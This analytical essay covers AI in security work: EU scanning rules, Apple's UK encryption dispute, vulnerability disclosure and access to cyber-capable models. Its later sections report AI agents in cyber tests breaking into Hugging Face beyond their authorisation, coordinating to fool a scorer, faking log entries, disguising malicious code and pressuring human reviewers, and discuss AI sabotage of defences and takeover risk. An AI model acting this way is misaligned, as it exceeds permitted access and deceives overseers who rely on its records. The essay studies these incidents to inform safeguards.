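In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". Rudl (2026) recalls in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the draft included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part, and the member states did too after years of negotiation.

Meanwhile, temporary rules have allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The first version expired on 3 April 2026, and the EU reinstated the rules that summer until 3 April 2028, this time ruling out client-side scanning. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* adds that a person must confirm each suspected case before a company may report it to the authorities, so that a software error alone cannot put anyone under suspicion. However, this also means that a stranger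 may look at the innocent family photo.

At the start of December 2026, the permanent law was still unfinished. The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, and at least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants companies to search only for known images, only among specific suspects and only with a judge's approval. Its proposal would raise the base rate, because people whom the police already suspect are more likely to be offenders than the general public. It would also miss offenders whom nobody suspects but whom scanning everyone might find.

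Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law, but a document leaked on 1 December put this in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which was chairing the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this might allow companies to introduce client-side scanning. Ambassadors met on 2 December, and the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, though Reuter thought this far from certain. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page on the website of a long-standing campaigner against the law, reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had signed an open letter against scanning everyone.

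### The British demand for Apple's backups

The dispute in Britain is about security hardening itself. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys to a user's iCloud backups, photos and notes on the user's devices. When it is on, Apple cannot read the data, and neither can a thief who breaks into Apple's servers or a police officer who brings Apple a warrant.

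The British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring it to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering in Britain the setting that prevents it from reading them. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that the first demand could have reached users in other countries and that the government withdrew it after American objections. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, then reportedly issued a new demand covering only British users, which Apple challenged in July 2026.

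On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases, publicly confirmed that the British government had served Apple with an encryption notice. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and that a full hearing will follow in the first half of 2027. British users still cannot turn the setting on, but iMessage and FaceTime remain end-to-end encrypted.

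The government compares an iCloud account to a home, a parcel or a car, which the police may search if a judge agrees. A spokesperson told Martin that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make decisions about public safety. Apple replies that it has never built a back door into its products and never will, and points to the growing number of data breaches. Both concerns are reasonable. If Apple holds the keys, the police can use them to investigate a murder, but a criminal who breaks into Apple's systems might be able to use them too.

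Encrypting backups hardens them in the most ordinary sense, because fewer attacks on them can then succeed. Apple's design protects users even from police with a valid warrant, but a democratic government objects and demands a design without that protection. As with the blood-testing machine, an intent-aligned AI would build whichever design its employer wanted. Step 3 therefore fails for some hardening work, even though it holds for the buffer overflow.

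### When reading becomes cheap

For most of the history of surveillance, a shortage of people to review the collected data limited its reach. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties. Large companies needed far more people to review users' posts, and Abelson and colleagues report that Facebook alone had 15,000 human moderators. They suggest that the cost of moderation may have encouraged companies to adopt end-to-end encryption, since companies cannot review messages encrypted this way.

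Reviewing the hospital's 1,020 daily alerts at ten minutes each would take one person 170 hours, or about 21 full working days. The hospital cannot spend that much staff time on alerts, so it will choose a higher threshold and leave most people alone, even if nobody there cares about privacy.

An AI could check each alert against the rota, the patient's transfers between wards and the nurse's earlier shifts. If it correctly dismissed 95% of the false alerts and wrongly dismissed 5% of the true ones, about 50 false alerts and 19 true ones would remain. Then 27% of the alerts passed to staff would be true, and checking them would take less than 12 hours a day. More thieves would be caught, and far fewer nurses would be questioned over false alerts. These rates are invented, and a real AI might flag the same unusual people as the detector did. Still, this filtering is a real advantage of AI,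 and it also benefits the people being watched.

The savings also tempt management to monitor more. Suppose it adds ten million emails, searches and door openings a day, and these reveal no further thieves. With the same error rates, the detector raises 10,000 more false alerts, and the AI fails to filter out 500 of them. The share of correct alerts falls to about 3%, and employees lose privacy because the hospital now reads their email.

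People disagree about whether reading by a machine is as intrusive as reading by a person. Many would prefer an AI that checks a message and forgets it to a curious colleague who might gossip about it. Others object mainly to what an employer can do with the information, and care little who reads it first. The view that machine reading is less intrusive is fairly convincing if the AI deletes everything except evidence of theft, but much less so if management can later ask it what else was in the messages.

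Intent alignment may make this worse. Suppose the AI is looking for stolen records and reads an email in which a nurse says she is pregnant or plans to resign. An AI that tries hard to do what its operator wants might tell her manager, who would like to know, without being asked. Flechais and Chalhoub describe Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting. The nurse wrote to a friend, and telling her employer would break the norms of friendship. To behave well, the AI needs a firm instruction to use what it reads only for finding theft, but it does not need to accept this theory.

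When analysis takes little human effort, it is also easier to leave people out of the decision. Researchers in the late 1980s hoped that detection systems would one day respond to intrusions unsupervised, but in 1999 Axelsson thought this was still a long way off. An AI can now plausibly lock a suspicious account within seconds, which is valuable if a thief is copying the whole database but could be dangerous if the account belongs to a doctor in the middle of an operation. The hospital might let the AI slow down bulk copying on its own but require a person to approve anything that locks out clinical staff or accuses someone. The human check in the EU's temporary rules serves a similar purpose.

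### Watching less without going blind

Defenders of monitoring can fairly say that much of the harm comes from doing it carelessly. The hospital could log access to records but not emails or searches. It could delete log entries after a fixed period, although this would destroy evidence against a thief who goes unnoticed for longer. Reviewers could see "employee 417" instead of a name until a second person agrees that the case deserves a closer look. People who know an innocent nurse would then rarely come to suspect her.

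European law already contains some of these ideas. Flechais and Chalhoub cite data-protection principles under which organisations should collect no more data than they need, use it only for the stated purpose and not keep it too long. They also describe a three-part test from human-rights law, under which an intrusion on privacy must be lawful, have a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. In the hospital's case, whether reading emails is necessary depends on whether it would catch thieves that the access log would miss, and it would often catch very few such thieves.

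Analysis on the device can also help. Each workstation on the ward could score its own activity and send only serious alerts to the security office, which would avoid building a central database of everyone's behaviour. This resembles client-side scanning, and the objection of Abelson and colleagues partly applies, because keeping the analysis on a device offers little protection if someone else chooses what it looks for and receives the results. The case for it is stronger on the hospital's workstations than on a nurse's private phone, because the hospital owns the workstations and can tell its staff what the software checks.

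Independent review can give staff and patients a say in the detection rules and the threshold. A panel with their representatives could approve both, and inspect a sample of the alerts each month, including those the AI dismissed. Review can be slow, as in Britain, where the government refused for almost two years to admit that Apple had received a notice. A hospital panel could work much faster, and it would hear from people the head of IT might not think to ask.

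These limits protect the staff partly from the hospital's own management, so an AI that answers only to management cannot guarantee that they hold. If the head of IT tells it to start reading emails or to reveal who employee 417 is, an intent-aligned AI may warn him and then comply. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping the table that links numbers to names on a separate system that the AI cannot access and the head of IT can access only with the panel's approval.

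## Choosing whose systems are protected first

An AI can find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so some repairs have to wait. Each repair may be as uncontroversial as the fix to the hospital's 64-byte buffer, but their order determines who stays exposed for another month. People also have to decide who hears about a flaw first and which defenders may use the best AI. Step 3 of the argument can therefore be true of every repair without being true of the order in which people make them.

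### From private report to publication

Suppose the hospital's server reads scanned letters with an open-source library that thousands of other organisations also use, and an AI discovers that a malicious scan can take over the server. If the AI's operator announces this at once, attackers learn about the flaw before a patch exists, but if the operator says nothing, the flaw stays open for an attacker to find. Security researchers usually choose coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the library's maintainers privately, give them a deadline, and publish the details later.

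Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes how the company handles flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Outside security firms check the findings, and the maintainers get a private report and time to issue a fix before Anthropic publishes the details.

While the report is private, everyone who runs the library is exposed, including the hospital, which can't protect itself because it hasn't heard of the flaw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) mentions three critical flaws in "a popular database" without naming it. Withholding the name was sensible because the flaws hadn't been fixed, but an organisation reading the announcement couldn't tell whether it used that database.

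A disclosure deadline stops maintainers from ignoring a report indefinitely. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that, by long-standing convention, finders publish after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. It has since tightened its own policy and now aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out, unless it has a compelling security reason not to. A short deadline gives attackers less time to discover the same flaw before users know about it. But if the deadline passes without a patch, every user is exposed to anyone who reads the announcement.

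Once the maintainers release a patch, a hospital that installs it the same evening is safe from that attack. One that waits may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the library to see what changed. Publishing the details helps defenders search their logs for earlier break-ins, but it also helps less skilled attackers.

Some users learn about a security flaw before others. In 2014, Cloudflare repaired its servers before the public announcement of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library. Yahoo was still exposed when the news broke. Warning a few large companies early can protect millions of people quickly, but it also makes a leak more likely, and a leak would hurt the people who had no warning.

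### When a government keeps the flaw

A government that finds a flaw can tell the vendor, or keep it secret and use it to break into other people's computers. American officials decide which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision.

Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The secretariat informs the other agencies, and those with a stake argue before a review board for disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The board's members come from the intelligence services, defence, law enforcement, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Energy and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find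 the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or criminal investigations. They also consider how companies and allies would react to learning that the government had known about it. If the members can't agree, they vote. When they decide to keep a flaw secret, they review the decision every year.

The NSA built a hacking tool, now known as EternalBlue, on a flaw in Windows that it had kept secret for years. After the agency lost control of the tool, Microsoft learned of the flaw and released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA may have gained valuable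 intelligence from the flaw, but the patients in those hospitals had no say in whether that was worth the risk.

An AI could help with the board's factual questions, such as counting the hospitals that run the software or estimating how soon another AI would find the same flaw, but it can't calculate how many cancelled surgeries an intelligence source is worth. An intent-aligned AI at the NSA and one at the health department could reach the same factual conclusions and still recommend opposite decisions, because their operators want different things.

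The number of flaws may become a problem too. The government disclosed 39 flaws through this process in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a declassified report that doesn't include how many it kept. If AI raises the number reaching the board to thousands a year, its members won't have time to discuss each one and may be tempted to let an AI weigh them instead.

### Who may use the strongest models

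In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could make it much easier for unskilled people to find and exploit flaws. It instead offered the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations for open-source security.

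In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to choose, but a hospital with 8,000 patients would never qualify by itself, so its protection would depend on whether the companies that make its software qualified.

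Partners also knew things that outsiders didn't, and at first they had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed this in May, letting partners warn regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure norms.

Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Some applicants wanted the model for security products they sold, so if refused they could lose business as well as protection.

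Indian companies also complained that Glasswing had no Indian members at first. According to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026), Nasscom, India's technology trade association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian firms maintain code used worldwide and should be included. The June expansion did include India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients. Anthropic responded to the wider demand for access by saying that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

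The US government also has control over who can use Anthropic's models. In June it used an export-control order to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the government let selected organisations use Mythos again at the end of the month. A defender in another country could thus lose its best tool because of a US government decision. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reports that India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, later gained access but ran only small experiments, because it did not want to expose sensitive data to a model on servers it didn't control. The article also cites a Financial Times story that Anthropic was helping the NSA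 use Mythos for offensive operations. GovCon Wire repeats a US official's statement that the NSA got access through Glasswing.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes in detail. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August.

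| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, and some maintainers and individual researchers | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | The same work plus authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids |
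| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Advanced attack testing and research into flaws |

OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do, and asks for legal declarations. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI weighs the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

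OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach its "critical" level of cyber capability, to Daybreak customers on 3 September, before a wider release. According to OpenAI's help page, at the end of November an individual with Blue approval got Astra with the same safeguards as any other customer. Only organisations with Red approval could have Astra refuse fewer security requests. A volunteer who is the sole maintainer of a popular library cannot apply for Red approval.

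These limits matter most for work that resembles an attack. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws to break into a system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for Red customers, completed 95% of them, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access. Blue access may still be enough for a maintainer checking a patch. But defenders sometimes have to build an attack to show that a flaw is serious, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

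Access was much broader by December. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations in November, and on 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that qualified American public-sector teams could use it on a government cloud service. The hospital could now apply for Defense Access if it had a security team and could prove it had the required controls. A village clinic with neither would probably still depend on its suppliers.

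### Small organisations and shared code

Someone can accept all these admission criteria and still object to the result. A bank with a large security team gets the model and spends the summer repairing its systems. A three-person company that runs appointment bookings for local clinics has nobody to fill in the application, let alone check 300 suspected flaws. If the bank becomes harder to rob, criminals may attack the booking company instead.

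Protecting some organisations could even increase the total number of victims. In an invented example, a gang makes 100 attempts a month, half against large organisations, where 10% succeed, and half against small ones, where 20% succeed, so it has 15 victims a month. AI then cuts the success rate against large organisations to 1%, and the gang moves 40 of its attempts to small ones. It now has about 18 victims a month, almost all of them small, although nobody's defences got worse. Improving defences on average can therefore harm the organisations that were already worst protected. The total loss may still fall, because large organisations have more to steal, and a real gang may move fewer of its attempts for the same reason.

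The usual reply is that large and small organisations share much of their software. If Google or a bank pays to find a flaw in an open-source library, the maintainers' patch also protects the clinic, for free. This reply is strong for shared code but much weaker for code that only the bank uses, and most of the flaws Anthropic has counted may not be in shared code. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, while Anthropic's open-source scans found another 5,500 between April and October. Some of the partners' systems are products that millions of people use, so those repairs will benefit others too. The larger figure is also rough because, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), it comes from 33 survey reports covering only some of the partners, who sorted their findings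 in different ways.

A patch to shared code can help others only after a maintainer accepts it. By 22 May, according to figures that Openwall (2026) copied from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, about 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12%. The number of flaws without a known patch still rose from 1,499 to 4,458, because over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no more reports arrived.

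In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to understand it. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and many of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. A shortage of maintainers probably also explains part of the low number. Anthropic's May update, which longform.social quotes, describes maintainers who were already dealing with many poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design patches. AI can draft patches, but a maintainer still has to check them because some are wrong.

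The 30-day deadline therefore looks risky. If Anthropic applied it strictly, it would publish many serious flaws before anyone had repaired them. It doesn't seem to have applied the earlier 90-day limit strictly. In June, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings were past their deadline and still unpublished. Delaying publication helps overworked maintainers and their users, but it also means Anthropic decides case by case how long the public stays uninformed.

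Users then have to install the patch. Microsoft released its patch two months before WannaCry, but hundreds of thousands of computers still didn't have it when the attack began. A hospital may delay because it has to test the patch with its blood-testing machines, or because nobody there knows that its scanner software contains the vulnerable library. Small organisations do get fixes to shared code, but often later than a bank that employs people to install them.

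Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded with money and tools. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August and free regular scans for open-source projects in October. OpenAI is offering subsidised access to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and maintainers, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees nothing. Free scans alone could lengthen the maintainers' backlog, so paying people to review and install patches may help more. When it introduced the scans, Anthropic (2026) said its partners had found many flaws but conceded that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress fund work by open-source projects, smaller businesses and local utilities, and that the executive branch help decide which flaws take priority.

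### Three systems and three queues

Suppose a city has found serious flaws in its tax-payment system, its public hospital's server and its bus-ticket app, and has one team to repair them. Its AI estimates what would happen on average if each flaw stayed open for a month:

| System | Money lost | Deaths | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax payments | $4 million | 0 | 400,000 |
| Hospital server | $200,000 | 0.4 | 8,000 |
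| Bus-ticket app | $500,000 | 0.01 | 2 million |

The death figures are averages, so 0.4 could mean a 4% chance of an attack that kills ten people. The app has a small figure because the journeys it stores could reveal where someone hiding from a violent partner lives.

The city gets a different queue for each thing it might care about:

- By money at risk: tax payments, bus-ticket app, hospital.
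- By lives at risk: hospital, bus-ticket app, tax payments.
- By number of users: bus-ticket app, tax payments, hospital.

Every system comes first in one queue, and an AI with perfect estimates would still need to know which queue the city wants. Combining the measures doesn't avoid the choice. If the city counts each death as a loss of v dollars, the hospital should come before the tax system when

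200,000 + 0.4v > 4,000,000,

which means when v is above $9.5 million. An official who puts the figure at $5 million would repair the tax system first, and one who puts it at $15 million would start with the hospital.

Some of the scheduling requires no such judgment. Suppose the city cares only about money, and the tax system takes ten days to repair while the app takes one. The tax system's flaw costs about $133,000 a day and the app's about $17,000. Repairing the tax system first would delay the app's repair by ten days and cost about $167,000, while repairing the app first would delay the tax system's repair by one day and cost about $133,000. The app should go first, although it has much less money at risk. The city can safely leave this calculation to the AI.

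The AI could also merge duplicate reports, estimate how long repairs will take, and space out its reports so that maintainers can keep up. If a museum's website has the least money, the fewest lives and the fewest users at risk, the AI can put it last without asking. It can start repairs once the city has approved a rule, provided it works only on the systems it is allowed to touch, which AI models have not always done. When the order depends on an uncertain estimate, it should tell the city. For example, if the hospital's figure were 0.2 deaths instead of 0.4, the hospital would come first only if v exceeded $19 million.

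City officials should choose the rule, preferably after hearing from patients and others who may have to wait. They should also set a maximum wait, because new flaws keep arriving and a small hospital might never reach the front of the queue if the rule ranks systems by number of users. For emergencies, such as an attack already under way, they can decide in advance what the AI may do without asking. Current practice in the American public-sector programme is more cautious. People who know the systems still verify flaws, approve repairs and decide which problems come first.

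People outside the city may also need protection from its priorities. Suppose two neighbouring towns use the same bus-ticket app. The city's officials might prefer to keep the flaw secret until they finish their own repairs, and an intent-aligned AI would probably comply. A rule that the AI must promptly report every flaw to the software's maker would help the towns, but only if the city adopts it, or a law requires it, before the officials have a reason to want an exception.

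## What an AI needs before it can be trusted with agreed security work

Nobody at the hospital wants to keep the overflow in the 64-byte buffer. If the staff also agree on when to repair it and on keeping the laboratory's blood-testing machine working, the AI has no contested value question to answer. The hospital still has to trust the AI, because it will read and change the server's code and tell people what it did.

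An intent-aligned AI would do several things that the order to fix the buffer may never mention:

- It stays within its scope. If the search for the flaw leads to the supplier's computers, it stops there, even if it could log in and repair the supplier's copy too.
- It reports honestly, including repairs that failed and anything it broke on the way.
- It plants no flaws, and it tells the hospital about every flaw it finds.
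- It tries to make the server safe, not just to pass the tests. A patch that blocks only the 65-letter request the testers use would pass and leave the server open.
- It asks when an order is unclear, and says so when it can't do the job.
- It takes orders only from people entitled to give them. A comment in the code telling it to upload the patient list isn't an order.

Few people would dispute these requirements. An AI that wanted what its operator wanted would meet them all if it also judged the operator's wishes correctly. Firm limits on scope are most useful when it judges them wrongly. For example, the AI might believe that the head of IT would welcome a repair to the supplier's computers, but if it stays out of them anyway, its mistake does no harm.

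### Why an AI might spoil the defences

As Cotra argues, a misaligned AI has as much reason to sabotage defences as to sabotage alignment research. People may later use either against it. Suppose an AI has an aim that its developers would remove if they knew about it. Alignment research might expose the aim, and good computer security might stop the AI from copying itself to other machines or altering the records of what it did.

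Choosing a repair that people agree on avoids conflict among them, but not the conflict between people and a misaligned AI. Two doctors who disagree about everything in medical ethics both gain when a buffer overflow is fixed in a server they rely on, but an AI that may want to get into that server next year loses a way in.

The best answer to Cotra is that people can check patches. Nobody has a quick test of whether a new alignment method will work on a more capable AI, but anyone can send the patched server a 65-letter request to see whether the buffer still overflows. If the AI must also prove that every write stays inside the buffer, a sound proof checker will reject any patch that leaves the overflow open.

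The proof covers only the property that someone specified. The same patch could weaken the login check a few lines down. A reviewer who noticed might take the planted flaw for an ordinary mistake, because roughly one in five patches from the best teams in DARPA's competition were wrong without any sign of bad intent.

Concealment is harder to catch, because a flaw that the AI finds and doesn't report gives nobody a patch to check. Honest systems miss flaws too. The seven in DARPA's final together missed 9 of the 63 planted ones. The hospital could plant some flaws of its own and see whether the AI reports them. If the AI finds all k of them but conceals each with probability h, the chance that it conceals at least one is

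1 − (1 − h)^k.

Planting 20 flaws gives an 88% chance of catching an AI that conceals 10% of what it finds, but only an 18% chance of catching one that conceals 1%. The test won't catch an AI that can tell planted flaws from real ones, because it will report all the planted ones. The hospital could also have another company's model search the same code, which helps if the two models miss different things and don't cooperate.

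Checking the patches also doesn't show what else the AI does with its knowledge. Until the repairs are finished, it has a list of ways to break into the server, which is what an attacker would want.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that having people check everything AIs do slows progress, but that ending the checks gives the AIs the power to take over. With patching, this tradeoff is easier because machines can do much of the checking, but it doesn't go away. People still have to look for changes that the tests don't cover, and open-source maintainers already have thousands of reports waiting.

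### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

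The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of attacking skill. Each agent received a program with a flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The instructions allowed no other method, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the permitted way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack.

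About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for ways to deceive it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, most of them hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had got the flag, so the agents could have handed in the flags they already had.

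Many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's computers. Another noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but then treated another agent's "GO" message, which gave a six-minute deadline, as permission.

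The agents' reporting was no better. About 7% of the records contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, though they may have missed subtler ones. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless description. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

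The investigation had serious limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. A commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected to calling the report independent, because OpenAI also decides whether to invite the investigators back. But OpenAI's account confirms the central facts, which are embarrassing for the company.

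The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious. A hospital that asks one AI to review another's patches could have the same problem, even if neither AI is trying to deceive the hospital.

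The agents were gaming a test, which is different from the sabotage Cotra warns about. The investigators found no agent that wanted weak defences for their own sake, and the agents' stated reasons for faking records always concerned the automated scorer, never a human reader. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) still considers the incident more than halfway to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She cites the number of agents, their cooperation and the ambition of their projects. A reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. Either way, an AI that fakes its records to fool a scorer also leaves its operator with false records.

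### Other incidents in 2026

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during a routine cyber evaluation between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two.

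In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, it pressured the human reviewers and their AI coding tools to run the code. When people questioned its actions, it reportedly altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The case supports the reply to Cotra because a human check worked, but it also shows that an AI may try to influence the person doing the checking.

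Accounts of the agents' instructions differ. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and did not explicitly tell them what they must not do there. OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways the prompt prohibited. The prompt may have ruled out some uses in general terms without listing specific acts. If so, the OpenAI model disobeyed an instruction, while Mythos 5 may have done something that nobody had thought to forbid.

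### From attack tests to repair work

AISI's figure of 10 runs out of 122 doesn't measure the chance that a hospital's patching AI will attack an outsider, because the agents at OpenAI and AISI were taking tests of attacking skill. The testers had also reduced the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes AISI admitting that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour.

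After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model broke into the surrounding computers during ExploitGym. OpenAI says the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and its usual software. It also says that its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it had not applied to this test, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and even if its findings are right, a hundredth of the original rate could still mean some break-ins at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

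Some of the conditions that led to the attack also arise in repair work. The hospital's AI may receive a report of a flaw that doesn't exist, or a faulty test that every correct patch fails. To confirm a real flaw, it often has to build a working attack and try it on a copy of the server. If the hospital rewards it only for closing reports, it will have a reason to cheat on the impossible ones.

Agents have also taken shortcuts on ordinary programming tasks. Sumner's copies of Claude, for example, emptied functions to make a program compile. OpenAI found a worse case while reviewing its training, in which an agent that had to recreate a software package broke into the original through the testing interface and copied it. The agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then concluded, "We just need solve. Fine."

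OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also wants to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original permissions during long jobs. These aims match much of what the hospital needs.

The hospital can reduce the temptation by accepting "I could not reproduce this flaw" as a finished job. It can also give the AI a named person to contact, since some of OpenAI's agents considered reporting a problem but saw no way to do so.

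### Disobedience or missing values

The simplest reading of the Hugging Face attack is that the agents disobeyed their instructions, which limited them to one flaw in one program. People who disagree about privacy or policing can still agree that the agents should not have broken into another company. Better opinions on such contested questions would not have helped. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

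On this reading, step 3 still holds, because keeping to the task required no contested judgment. The attack is a bigger problem for step 5, which says that intent alignment is enough for hardening. That helps little if developers can't reliably produce intent alignment. The attack fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all.

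Another reading is that an AI must itself care about people outside the job. If AISI hadn't told its agents which acts to avoid, protecting the maintainer depended partly on the agents recognizing for themselves that they shouldn't deceive a stranger. OpenAI's instructions were clearer, but many agents ignored them, and some of those that held back gave moral reasons. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" when it saw other agents gaining control of Hugging Face's machines.

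A defender of the argument can reply that an intent-aligned AI would also have left the maintainer alone. AISI clearly didn't want its agents to deceive strangers, just as the person who orders pink cars doesn't want anyone run over. This reply is sound if the AI is intent-aligned. But the AI's own values might still restrain it when it fails to obey its operator, or when its operator doesn't care about strangers.

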